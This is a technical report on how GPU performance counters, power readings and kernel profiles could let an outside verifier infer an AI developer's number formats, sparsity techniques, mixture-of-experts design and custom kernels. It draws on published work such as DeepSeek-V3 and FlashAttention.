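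If the developer's own records show 180 million tokens per GPU, the work was mostly in FP8. The comparison is slightly less clear because many developers save memory by repeating parts of the forward pass, which can increase the operations per token by up to a third. Even with full repetition, FP8 training would process about 137 million tokens in the hour, 50% more than BF16 training without repetition.

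This method works only if the size of the model is known. If the developer keeps it secret, an outsider can't rule out that the developer processed the same 180 million tokens in BF16 with a model of 4 billion weights. For a mixture of experts, the relevant figure is the number of weights each token uses, which is harder for an outsider to guess.

Memory traffic is more useful when a model is generating text. At each step, the chip reads the weights from memory once to produce the next token for all the users it serves together. If the 8-billion-weight model takes 200 steps a second, reading the weights needs 3.2 trillion bytes a second in BF16, 1.6 trillion in FP8 and 0.9 trillion in FP4. A B200's memory delivers about 8 trillion, so field 1005, memory activity, would be roughly 40%, 20% or 11%. The stored text of each conversation adds traffic, and long conversations can obscure the difference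 between formats. Memory traffic also reveals only how the developer stores the weights. If the kernels convert them before multiplying, the arithmetic may be in a wider format.

The amount of memory in use can sometimes rule out a format. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB in a 16-bit format, so if it runs entirely on one chip with 80 GB of memory, its weights must be stored in fewer bits. High memory use is weak evidence for any particular format, because AI software often reserves most of a GPU's memory in advance.

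Traffic between chips can also hint at the number format. DCGM fields 1011 and 1012 cover traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs. During training, the chips regularly exchange gradients, the corrections to each weight. An observer who knows the number of weights and how the developer divided the work among the chips can estimate how many bytes each gradient takes. The gradients may be in a different format from the multiplications, because many developers combine gradients at higher precision.

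### Why the clock speed matters

Without the clock correction, the formula overestimates the throughput of NVIDIA's sample run on an A100, measured at 253 trillion operations a second, by about 15%. If the clock explains the whole difference, the chip was running at about 1,230 MHz instead of its rated 1,410 MHz. NVIDIA does not give the clock speed for the run, but a drop of that size is normal for a chip that has reached its power limit.

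A 15% error is too small to confuse BF16 with FP8 when a developer uses only one of them, but it matters more when they mix the two. Suppose token counts show that a chip did 1.3 times as many operations as BF16 alone would allow at full clock. FP8 accounted for 30% of the busy tensor cycles if the clock was at its maximum, but 49% if the clock had dropped as far as it seems to have in NVIDIA's run.

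The correction can be larger for a chip that is idle part of the time. In one example, Wassermann and colleagues correct a raw GPM reading of multiprocessor use from 30% to 44% by accounting for the clock and for time when no kernel was running.

Raw speed is an even less reliable sign of the number format than uncorrected activity. An A100 is rated to run INT8 twice as fast as FP16, but the fastest kernels that Kimpson and colleagues ran reached 308 trillion operations a second in INT8 and 247 trillion in FP16, so INT8 was only 1.25 times as fast. An observer who expected the speed to double would have missed the change of format.

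### Energy per operation

Narrow formats also use less energy per operation because fewer circuits switch. Power readings are therefore a possible second observation, which a host can take without performance counters. Kimpson and colleagues treat the energy of an operation as roughly the product of four factors: the format, the values of the numbers, the distance the data travels within the chip, and the square of the supply voltage. Clock speed does not affect this energy directly, but a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

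To measure these factors, the researchers ran a large matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 settings, one for each combination of five formats, two data locations and six sets of input values. In each measurement, the chip repeated the multiplication for about a second and a half. The researchers measured every setting more than once and calculated energy per operation by dividing the energy recorded by the chip's own counter by the known number of operations. To isolate the effect of the format, they held the data location and input values fixed and calculated the ratio between the formats that used the most and least energy. They repeated this for every combination of location and values and took the median ratio. They used the same method for the other two factors.

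The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.88, with zeros using the least energy. Whether the data stayed in the chip's second-level cache or passed through it changed the energy by only 4%, though the team expects data location to matter more for kernels that do less arithmetic on each number they fetch. The team could not control the clock on the shared machine, and the clock speed stayed within 3% of a constant value during these tests. They therefore used an estimated factor of 1.5 from device physics for the effect of voltage instead of measuring it.

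The factor of 13.5 makes energy look like a better indicator of format than it is. It compares INT8 with FP32, which ran on the ordinary units instead of the tensor cores, and few developers would run most of a large model in FP32. Among the formats that AI developers actually choose between, the differences are much smaller:

| Format on the A100 | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
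| INT8 | 0.79 to about 1.5 | Lower end measured, upper end estimated |
| FP16 | 1.10 to 2.19 | Measured |
| BF16 | About the same as FP16 | Measured order |
| TF32 | Between FP16 and FP32 | Measured order |
| FP32 | About 10 to 19.5 | Upper end measured, lower end estimated |

*A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The estimates apply the measured effects of input values and data location to the end of the range that Kimpson and colleagues report.*

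Energy per operation clearly distinguishes FP32 from the 16-bit formats and INT8, but not FP16 from BF16. INT8 and FP16 overlap from about 1.1 to 1.5 picojoules because changing the input values can alter the energy more than switching between these two formats does. With the inputs that used the least energy, FP16 used only about 1.4 times as much energy per operation as INT8. TF32 would be clearly distinguishable from FP16 only if it used about twice as much energy on the same data.

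Because the energy ranges overlap, adding energy to a tensor activity reading can sometimes rule out a format but generally can't identify one. Suppose an A100 at 60% activity and full clock draws 350 watts. If the work is in FP16, the chip is performing 187 trillion operations a second at 1.9 picojoules each, which is within the FP16 range. If the work is in INT8, it is performing 374 trillion at 0.94 picojoules each, which is within the INT8 range. At 250 watts, INT8 would need only 0.67 picojoules per operation, less than the lowest value measured, so the observer could rule it out.

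Kimpson and colleagues also demonstrated the ambiguity on real hardware. They ran a set of FP16 multiplications on inputs that took a lot of energy to process, then ran the same number on inputs that took less and used the saved energy for additional INT8 work. The two runs used the same total energy, although the additional work amounted to 19–41% of what the chip could have done in FP16 over the whole period.

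Real models fit the ranges less well than isolated multiplications do. In a separate experiment, the team converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, to INT8 and ran it on ordinary text. Each operation used 2.5 or 3.2 picojoules, depending on the shape of the inputs. Both figures are above the whole FP16 range, even though they exclude the chip's idle power. The layer's attention step still ran in FP16, and scaling the numbers also used energy. An observer who compared the layer with the table would have guessed a wider format than INT8.

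When the researchers repeated the measurements on three more A100s, the ends of the ranges agreed to within 2 to 3%. An observer could therefore calibrate on one chip and apply the results to others of the same model. Hopper and Blackwell would need new measurements, since the A100 supports neither FP8 nor FP4.

### What a mixture of formats says about a training recipe

Developers don't train large models in FP8 or FP4 alone, because some calculations need more precision. Deciding which ones is a large part of the skill. Two published recipes show how much of that decision might be visible in the counters.

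The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its FP8 method in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The large matrix multiplications in the linear layers ran in FP8 in both the forward and backward passes, while attention, normalisation, expert routing and the output layer stayed in BF16 or FP32.

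By a rough count from the model's published dimensions, about a seventh of the tensor operations are in BF16. Because BF16 runs at half the speed of FP8, these operations would take up about a quarter of the busy tensor cycles if kernels in both formats ran equally close to their peaks. If FP8 work does not count towards the half-precision field, DCGM's breakdown would consistently show half-precision activity at about a quarter of the total. An observer could sensibly guess that the linear layers were in FP8 and attention was in BF16, but running attention in FP8 and some linear layers in BF16 could produce the same ratio.

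DeepSeek's scaling method might also show up in the counters. Because FP8 covers a narrow range of values, DeepSeek gave a separate scale factor to each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) and each 128 by 128 block of weights. The H800's tensor cores also kept too few bits in their running totals, so after every 128 products the kernel moved the partial sum to the ordinary FP32 units, which applied the scale factors and added the result to a more precise total.

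This adds one FP32 multiply-add for every 128 in FP8. Judging by the H100's peaks of 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 67 trillion in FP32, the extra work would use almost a quarter of the FP32 units' capacity while the tensor cores ran at full speed. It would be hard to pick out from other FP32 work in DCGM averages, but a per-kernel profile would show it clearly. The kernel on the Jetson Thor seems to have needed one FP32 multiply-add for each entry of the result, whereas DeepSeek's method needs 32 when 4,096 products go into each entry. Dividing 4,096 by 32 gives the interval of 128.

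*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4, its version of FP4, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. NVIDIA kept roughly 15% of the linear layers in BF16 and rounded gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. It also multiplied some of the inputs by a fixed matrix that spreads out unusually large values. It found that switching from FP4 to BF16 late in training removed most of the small remaining loss in quality.

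The late switch would probably be the easiest part of this recipe to detect. An observer would see the half-precision share jump on a certain day and stay high, and could recognize this without knowing the model's size or the exact peak rates. Even if the observer could see only total tensor activity, the chip would suddenly process fewer tokens at the same activity.

The choice between NVFP4 and MXFP4, an industry-standard version of FP4, would be much harder to detect. According to Triton, NVFP4 has an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers and MXFP4 has one for every 32, so they take 4.5 and 4.25 bits per number. This 6% difference is too small to find in an average of memory activity. An observer who knew the size of the matrices might be able to measure it for a single kernel.

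| Part of the recipe | DCGM or GPM averages | Per-kernel profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work in FP8 or FP4 | Probably, by subtraction | Yes, from the metric names |
| Date of a switch between formats | Yes, if the observer has the breakdown or token counts | Only with profiles from before and after |
| Which layers stay in BF16 | No | Partly, from the order and size of the kernels |
| Format of the running total | No | Yes, from the metric names |
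| Size of the scaling blocks | No | Sometimes, from FP32 instructions or bytes moved |
| Rounding method | No | Not from a basic instruction count |

Much of this table is inference. The forum threads show real metrics with number formats in their names, but none for FP8 or FP4. The subtraction of DCGM fields relies on NVIDIA's definitions, and the DeepSeek-V3 figures are calculated from published dimensions and peak rates. A laboratory with a few B200s could test all of it by training small models with both recipes, recording the counters and asking an analyst who has not seen the code to match the readings to the recipes.

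## How counters reveal sparsity

"Sparsity" refers to several techniques that affect a chip in very different ways. Tensor cores can skip zeros in a 2:4 pattern, but they multiply scattered zeros like any other number. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier text. In both sparse attention and mixtures of experts, software decides what to leave out, and the chip runs the rest as ordinary dense multiplications.

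### Sparse tensor instructions

If four neighbouring weights are 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.2, a dense kernel stores all four and multiplies each by its matching input. With 2:4 sparsity, the software stores only 0.7 and −0.2, each with a 2-bit index that records its position in the group. The sparse instruction uses the indices to select the first and fourth inputs, then performs two multiplications instead of four.

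The 2:4 sparse instruction can cover twice the length of the matrix in each cycle (Qin, 2026, *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*), so it can run at up to twice the dense speed. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, and its groups of four must lie along the dimension over which the chip sums the products. The second restriction makes 2:4 sparsity awkward for training. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), the backward pass multiplies by the transposed weights, so the groups no longer line up with the order in which the hardware reads them. An observer is therefore more likely to find 2:4 sparsity in a model serving users than in one being trained.

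The indices also take up memory. Four BF16 weights need 64 bits in dense form and 36 bits in sparse form (two 16-bit values and two 2-bit indices), which is 9 bits per original weight. In FP8, the sparse form takes 5 bits per original weight.

A per-kernel profiler can show 2:4 sparsity directly, because the metrics in *Tensor Core Flops* separate sparse from dense operations for every format except FP64 and INT1. If `sm__ops_path_tensor_src_bf16_dst_fp32_sparsity_on` is above zero, the kernel used sparse instructions on BF16 numbers. Those metrics are for an Ampere chip, but the metric from the Jetson Thor ended in `sparsity_off`, so NVIDIA seems to have kept the distinction on Blackwell.

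The metric names don't indicate whether a sparse count includes the skipped multiplications. Before adding the count to a total, an inspector should run a sparse multiplication of known size and check whether the counter reports all the multiplications or only those performed.

### The same busy cycles, twice the operations

None of the profiling fields in NVIDIA's DCGM catalogue mentions sparsity. The tensor fields measure busy cycles, and a cycle spent on a sparse instruction most likely counts the same as one spent on a dense instruction. To see the difference, an observer would have to compare the busy cycles with the useful work done.

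Suppose the B200 from the earlier training example instead spends the hour processing users' prompts, with the same 8-billion-weight model, tensor activity and clock speed. Processing a prompt requires only the forward pass, which takes about 16 billion operations per token.

| Weights | Operations performed | Nominal operations | Tokens read | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 273 million | 16 GB |
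| 2:4 sparse BF16 | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 547 million | 9 GB |
| Dense FP8 | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 547 million | 8 GB |

*One hour at the same tensor activity. The nominal count includes skipped multiplications. The sparse row assumes that every weight matrix is sparse and that sparse instructions reach twice the dense rate.*

Sparse BF16 and dense FP8 are hard to tell apart here because they process the same number of tokens per busy cycle and their weights take up nearly the same memory. In Qin's measurements of real 8-billion-weight models, sparse BF16 took 9.3 GiB and dense FP8 took 8.5 GiB, compared with 15.0 GiB for dense BF16. DCGM's breakdown by instruction type could separate them if FP8 work does not count towards the half-precision field. High half-precision activity with twice the expected number of tokens would then point to 2:4 sparsity.

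A verifier also has to decide which operations a compute limit counts. Kimpson and colleagues count the operations that the silicon executes, so the same busy cycles in the same format give the same total with or without sparsity. A verifier who took the peak rate from the "sparse" line of a specification sheet would double-count the work.

Sparse kernels fall short of the doubled rate in practice. When Qin added 2:4 sparsity to FP8 weights, the linear layers ran 1.65 times as fast on an L40S, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card. The counters could still show twice as many tokens per busy cycle if the kernel loses time waiting for data, because its tensor activity falls too. The increase would be smaller if the instruction is slower than specified, as earlier Hopper tests cited by Qin found.

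A sparse model can run at nearly the same speed as a dense one, so speed alone may not reveal sparsity. Qin served models on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The sparse BF16 model processed 40,700 prompt tokens a second and the dense one 41,400. If the sparse instructions needed fewer cycles, tensor activity should have been clearly lower for the sparse model. Qin did not report tensor activity, so this remains a prediction.

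### How widely developers use 2:4 sparsity

NVIDIA has included sparse tensor cores in every GPU generation since Ampere, yet few people seem to use them for language models. In December 2024, Red Hat (2024) announced fast kernels for vLLM that combined 2:4 sparsity with FP8. By March 2026, vLLM's maintainers had removed 2:4 support. Qin says they removed it because few users relied on it, and that LLM Compressor, a popular tool for shrinking models, dropped it for the same reason.

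The main obstacle is quality, because deleting half the weights does more damage than rounding all of them. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2:4 pruning cut the reasoning accuracy of the open Chinese model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%. Qin compared adding 2:4 sparsity with moving to a narrower number format, and found that the narrower format was more accurate for any given amount of memory. For any given nominal speed, some dense format was both faster and more accurate.

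Sparsity becomes attractive only when a developer already uses the narrowest format the chip supports, which on an H100 is FP8. In that format, a sparse model processed prompts 27% faster than a dense one, but it needed a lot of retraining first. The dense FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of a set of school mathematics problems, and pruning without retraining reduced this to 3%. A sparse version that its developers retrained on 13 billion tokens solved 63%, while Qin's version, retrained on 1 billion, solved 31%.

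Blackwell's sparse FP4 mode is even harder to use, because the hardware keeps or drops weights in neighbouring pairs. Its kernels ran 1.4 times as fast as dense FP4 kernels. But after retraining on 1 billion tokens, the sparse model solved 13% of the problems, compared with 46% for the dense FP4 model.

Shao and colleagues offer a way around the quality problem by removing only two of every eight weights. They then rearrange each group of eight into three overlapping windows that each satisfy the 2:4 rule. The sparse tensor cores do six multiplications instead of eight, and the measured speedup was 1.33 times, close to the theoretical limit. A profile of such a kernel should show sparse operations even though the model keeps three quarters of its weights, so a non-zero sparse count does not prove that the developer removed half of them.

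All of this evidence comes from open-source software and published models. The largest developers write their own serving software, so vLLM's decision is weak evidence of what they do. If a profile showed one of them using sparse instructions heavily, it would suggest that the developer had found a way to preserve quality that most others lack.

### Zeros that the hardware does not skip

Developers can also prune weights without a fixed pattern, and many models produce zeros in their intermediate results. An ordinary dense kernel multiplies all of these zeros, so its operation count and busy cycles are the same however many there are. Neither DCGM's tensor fields nor a per-kernel operation count therefore shows the number of zeros.

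Power readings can reveal something about the data a GPU is processing, because a circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse measured this effect in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), using an A100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. They multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices with NVIDIA's standard kernels in FP32, INT8 and FP16, running FP16 both with and without tensor cores. They repeated each multiplication at least 10,000 times for each of ten random seeds and read the power every 100 milliseconds. They kept the matrix size fixed and changed only the values.

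The values in the matrices changed the power by up to 38%, while the running time of each multiplication stayed constant to about a microsecond. On both a V100 and an H100, multiplying random matrices used less power as the researchers replaced more of the values with zeros. Multiplying zeros still used energy, though. When Kimpson and colleagues added FP16 multiplications of only zeros to a ten-second run, each operation used about 0.77 picojoules on top of the chip's idle power.

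Estimating the share of zeros from power readings is much harder. Gregersen and colleagues also reduced power by sorting the values, drawing them from a small set and raising their average. In matrices they had already sorted, adding zeros initially increased power, which peaked at about 30–40% zeros in the floating-point formats. Readings on a chip rated at 300 watts also shifted by up to 10 watts when the cloud provider moved them to a different machine.

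The arrangement of zeros in a matrix can affect power draw more than their number. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) describes tests in which half of a matrix was zero and only the pattern varied. Power rose as the values changed more often from one row or column to the next, and in a checkerboard pattern the chip drew close to its rated maximum. High power therefore does not reliably indicate that a matrix has few zeros.

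Input values can also affect the running time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes the training software for the open Olmo models, reports that multiplications on a B300 took different amounts of time when only the values changed. This is probably because a chip at its power limit has to lower its clock when the inputs take more energy to process. Gregersen and colleagues chose matrices small enough to avoid this slowdown. At the power limit, the clock speed in DCGM might give the same faint, ambiguous signal as the power reading.

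In practice, counters miss little useful sparsity. Zeros that the hardware multiplies anyway do not make the computation faster. They become useful when a developer writes a kernel that skips them, which would lower the operation count that the counters record.

### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the software sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts. Each GPU runs a grouped matrix multiplication, a kernel that handles several experts in one launch. The software then collects and combines the experts' results. The multiplications are dense, so a per-kernel profile would show them as dense.

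Mixture-of-experts models do much less arithmetic per token than dense models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so generating a token takes about 74 billion operations, compared with 1,342 billion for a dense model of the same size. With 8-bit weights, both models would need 671 GB of memory across several GPUs.

DCGM reports both the memory in use (field 252) and the tensor and memory activity needed for this comparison. The simplest ratio to calculate is operations per byte moved, but it depends heavily on how many users the server handles together. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and selects only eight for each token, but the tokens from a large group of users together need nearly all 256.

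| Users served together | Weights read per step | Operations per step | Operations per byte | Dense model with the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 0.07 trillion | 2 | 1 user |
| 64 | 585 GB | 4.7 trillion | 8 | 4 users |
| 256 | 671 GB | 19 trillion | 28 | 14 users |

*Calculated from DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions, for 8-bit weights and evenly used experts. Each step produces one token per user. Stored conversation data is left out.*

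By this ratio, DeepSeek-V3 serving 256 users looks like a dense model serving 14 users, so an observer who doesn't know the number of users can't tell a mixture-of-experts model from a dense model with fewer users.

Knowing the number of tokens generated resolves much of this ambiguity. If the counters imply 74 billion operations per token, the model uses about 37 billion weights for each token. If the model also occupies 671 GB in an 8-bit format, it has about 671 billion weights in total, 18 times as many as it uses per token. An observer could then infer the model's central design choice, its sparsity, from only averages and a token count.

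The total is the less reliable part of that estimate. The same 671 GB could hold 336 billion weights in BF16 or about 1.2 trillion in NVFP4. Stored conversations and memory that servers reserve in advance also inflate the reading, and several smaller models on the same GPUs would look similar to one large model. Caching can also make the model seem to use fewer weights per token than it does, if the server reuses stored results for a prompt but the token count includes that prompt.

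During training, the GPUs process so many tokens at once that reading the weights accounts for little of the memory traffic. Dividing the operation count by the token count would still give the number of weights used per token, at six operations per weight, but the memory holds gradients, optimiser data and intermediate results as well as weights. The traffic between GPUs might be a better clue. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, each expert layer moves token data to the experts and back in the forward pass, and again in the backward pass. DCGM's NVLink fields would register this traffic when it stays within a server. However, a dense model split across GPUs also exchanges data at every layer, so heavy traffic alone is weak evidence of sparsity.

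A per-kernel profile gives much stronger evidence. Olmo-core's kernels have names such as `dispatchRowsPut` and `combineRowsReduceKernel`, which almost describe the technique. A developer could rename them, but the amount of work they do would still be evidence. In one Olmo-core benchmark, each GPU starts with 16,384 tokens and sends each one to eight of 128 experts. The expert kernels on each GPU then process about 131,000 rows on average, eight times the number of tokens. An observer who recovered both row counts from the kernels' operation counts and dimensions could work out that each token uses eight experts.

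Developers rarely keep their use of a mixture of experts secret. For example, vLLM version 0.27.0 added K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B, whose name gives its total and active weights in billions. If a developer does not publish these figures, the ratio between them and the number of experts are more sensitive than the fact that it uses the technique.

### Sparse attention

To generate a token, a model normally reads stored data for every earlier token in the conversation. With sparse attention, it reads the data for only some of them. If it selects 2,000 tokens from a conversation of 100,000, it reads 2% of the stored data at each layer, plus whatever data it needs to make the selection.

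The server usually still stores all 100,000 tokens, because a later step may select different ones. Memory use keeps growing with the conversation, while memory traffic per generated token levels off. When the server reads a long prompt, doubling the prompt's length quadruples the arithmetic for full attention. If each token draws on a fixed number of earlier ones, the attention arithmetic only about doubles, not counting the selection step.

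An observer would need to know how long the conversations are to use either pattern. Otherwise, low memory traffic could also mean that most conversations are short, that the server is holding conversations for users who have left, or that it stores them in a narrow number format. A per-kernel profile would separate attention from the other layers, and profiles at different conversation lengths could show how the work of attention grows with length.

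Sparse attention is in current use. vLLM's notes for version 0.25.0 include an option for it on Hopper chips. Some research systems also apply 2:4 instructions to attention, which would raise the sparse-operation metrics. Qin found little benefit from this because attention scores change with every input, so the GPU has to prune them as it runs, which left the multiplication at about half its dense speed.

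### Averages, profiles and missing tests

Qin measured the speed and accuracy of sparse models, and Gregersen et al. and Kimpson et al. measured power and energy, but none of them set out to identify sparsity from DCGM averages. A first test for 2:4 sparsity would take minutes. It would involve running the same layer with dense and sparse kernels on an H100 and comparing the busy tensor cycles per token. Mixtures of experts would need a larger trial, in which an analyst receives averages and token counts from several unnamed models and estimates their total and active weights.

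| Technique | DCGM averages | Per-kernel profile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:4 sparsity | Possibly, with token counts and a breakdown by format | Yes, from the sparse-operation metrics | Documented metric names on Ampere; inference for averages |
| Scattered zeros | At most a hint, from power | No | Power measurements on artificial matrices |
| Mixture of experts | Weights used per token, with token counts; total weights only roughly | Yes, from kernel names and row counts | Calculated from published designs |
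| Sparse attention | Only with conversation lengths | Probably, from profiles at several lengths | Inference |

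## How counters reveal custom kernels

A number format or a sparsity pattern changes the arithmetic a chip performs. A custom kernel usually does nearly the same arithmetic as the library kernel it replaces but spends less time waiting. It therefore shows up mostly in counters for memory traffic, waiting time and the pipes that work alongside the tensor cores.

Two DCGM fields matter more for revealing custom kernels than for identifying number formats. Field 1002, multiprocessor activity, is the share of time a multiprocessor had at least one warp present, averaged across the chip's multiprocessors. NVIDIA counts a warp as present even while it waits for data. Field 1003, occupancy, is the number of warps present as a share of the maximum the multiprocessors can hold.

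### What a custom kernel changes

Fusion combines several steps into one kernel. Separate kernels each read their inputs from main memory and write their results back, even if the next kernel needs those results immediately. A fused kernel loads the input once and keeps intermediate results on the chip, as Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) explain in *FlashAttention*. It moves fewer bytes, and tensor activity rises because the tensor cores wait less for memory. Memory activity usually falls, but by a smaller proportion than the number of bytes moved, because the fused kernel also finishes sooner.

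A kernel can also use warp specialisation, which gives different groups of threads, or warps, different jobs. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) uses producer warps that only load data and consumer warps that only compute. On Hopper, a single thread can start a transfer and leave the rest to a copy engine, so the kernel needs fewer address calculations and integer-pipe activity should fall. The consumers take most of the registers, so few warps fit on a multiprocessor, and occupancy can fall while tensor activity rises. The stall reasons can also look worse because producers spend much of their time waiting for consumers to catch up.

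A kernel that uses overlapping loads the next block of data, or runs a different kind of arithmetic, while the tensor cores are multiplying. It moves the same bytes and performs the same operations in less time, so tensor activity and memory activity rise by the same factor. Fusion tends to move them in opposite directions, so an observer can compare these changes to distinguish fusion from overlapping.

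A developer can also reserve some multiprocessors for communication with other GPUs. Multiprocessor activity stays high because the communication warps are always present, but tensor activity cannot exceed the share of multiprocessors left for arithmetic. Traffic between GPUs continues during the multiplications instead of coming in bursts between them.

| Technique | Occupancy | Tensor activity | Memory activity | Integer pipe | Stall reasons |
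|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Often down | Up | Down | Slightly down | Fewer waits for main memory |
| Different jobs for different warps | Down | Up | Up, as the run is shorter | Down on Hopper and later | More waits at barriers |
| Overlapping | Same or down | Up | Up by the same factor | Up by the same factor | Fewer waits for data and for tensor results |
| Reserved multiprocessors | Depends on the kernels | Capped, but up if communication used to hold up the work | Up if the run is shorter | Up on the reserved multiprocessors | Waits for other GPUs on the reserved multiprocessors |

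*Expected directions compared with a simpler program for the same task, inferred from how each technique works.*

### FlashAttention on a roofline plot

Attention is a good example for studying custom kernels through counters because every major version of FlashAttention, a family of fast attention kernels, has been published. For each token, an attention layer compares a query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, which gives one score per pair. The softmax operation turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. The comparing and averaging are matrix multiplications, while softmax consists largely of exponentials.

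Standard attention uses separate kernels that write the scores to main memory and read them back. FlashAttention is a fused kernel that works through the keys and values in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. Softmax subtracts the row's largest score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Both values depend on the whole row, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum as it processes the blocks. When a block contains a new maximum, the kernel multiplies its earlier results by a correction factor, so the answer matches that of standard attention apart from rounding.

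Dao and colleagues compared standard attention with FlashAttention on an A100. They ran the forward and backward passes on 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, using the attention dimensions of GPT-2 medium. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB to or from main memory and took 41.7 milliseconds, while FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds.

A roofline plot shows what limits each kernel. It plots speed, in operations per second, against the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. The maximum speed rises with operations per byte while memory bandwidth is the limit, then levels off at the chip's peak. For 16-bit tensor work on an A100, it levels off at about 200 operations per byte (312 trillion operations a second divided by 1.555 trillion bytes a second).

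Dao and colleagues list 66.6 billion operations for standard attention and 75.2 billion for FlashAttention, but the formula used in later FlashAttention papers gives about 825 and 962 billion for the matrix multiplications at these dimensions. FlashAttention has the higher count because it repeats one multiplication in the backward pass to avoid storing the attention scores. It would reach 3% of the A100's peak by the published count and 42% by the calculated one. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* gives 30–50% for the first version.

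Based on the calculated counts, standard attention runs at 20 trillion operations a second and performs 20 operations per byte, well within the range where memory bandwidth limits speed. FlashAttention runs at 132 trillion operations a second and performs 219 per byte, just past the point where compute becomes the limit. At the chip's full clock speed, tensor activity would rise from about 6% to 42%, while memory activity would fall only from 62% to 39%, although memory traffic fell by a factor of nine.

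Later versions mostly move straight up the plot. For a sequence of N tokens, a forward pass that reads each input once and writes each output once performs N/2 operations per byte, or 4,096 for 8,192 tokens. At that ratio, memory traffic is no longer the limit, and the improvements come from keeping the tensor cores busy.

| Kernel | GPU | Operations per byte | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Share of 16-bit peak |
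|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | A100 | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| FlashAttention | A100 | 219 | 132 | 42% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | Up to 4,096 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | Up to 4,096 | About 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | Up to 4,096 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | Up to 4,096 | 1,613 | 71% |

*The first two rows combine measured bytes and times with calculated operation counts. The other speeds are published figures, mostly the best result for each version, and their operations per byte are the upper limit for a forward pass over 8,192 tokens.*

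FlashAttention-2 fixed a problem that multiprocessor activity (field 1002) would have shown. According to ICLR Blogposts, the first version launched one thread block for each attention head of each sequence. A single long sequence with 32 heads therefore used at most 32 of the A100's 108 multiprocessors, which limited field 1002 to about 30%. FlashAttention-2 also divides the sequence, which gives 64 blocks per head for 8,192 tokens, enough to occupy every multiprocessor. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a speed of 230 trillion operations a second.

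On the H100, exponentials became the obstacle to faster attention. The chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit tensor operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. For attention heads of size 128, each score takes 512 tensor operations and one exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. Shah and colleagues hid much of that time by having one group of warps compute exponentials while another used the tensor cores.

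The B200 doubled the tensor rate per multiprocessor and left the exponential rate unchanged. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that, for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the tensor work and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles. They therefore compute 10–25% of the exponentials on the ordinary multiply-add units, with a polynomial accurate enough for BF16. They also skip most corrections to the running results, correcting only when the maximum has risen enough to matter.

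### What a profile of FlashAttention-4 would show

The polynomial should be visible in the count of special-function instructions. A kernel that processes one sequence of 8,192 tokens with 16 heads and no masking has to compute 1.07 billion exponentials, which takes 33.6 million warp instructions if the special-function pipe handles them all. If the kernel computes a quarter of them with the polynomial instead, that count drops to about 25 million, while multiply-add and integer instructions rise. The exponentials in the correction factors add less than 1%. An observer who knows how many exponentials attention requires could therefore notice that a quarter are missing from the special-function count, even without knowing about the technique.

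The division of labour between warps would also show up in the counters. Each FlashAttention-4 block has 512 threads, with two groups of 128 for softmax, one for corrections, and one to run the tensor cores and load data. If only one block fits on each multiprocessor, which has room for 2,048 threads, occupancy is 25%. High tensor activity at such low occupancy suggests specialised warps, although some ordinary matrix kernels produce similar readings.

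In the backward pass, the kernel runs thread blocks in pairs that share part of their input. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that this lowers the time spent on shared-memory traffic from 3,328 to 2,688 cycles per block of work, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. The pairing also halves the number of times blocks add their results to a common total in main memory. A per-kernel profile can count both kinds of traffic, but DCGM has no field for either.

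### DeepSeek's reserved multiprocessors

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives an example of reserving multiprocessors. Sending tokens to experts on other machines would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek ran the two at the same time. It set aside 20 of the H800's 132 multiprocessors for communication. Their warps divide the work of sending data between machines, forwarding it within a machine and receiving it.

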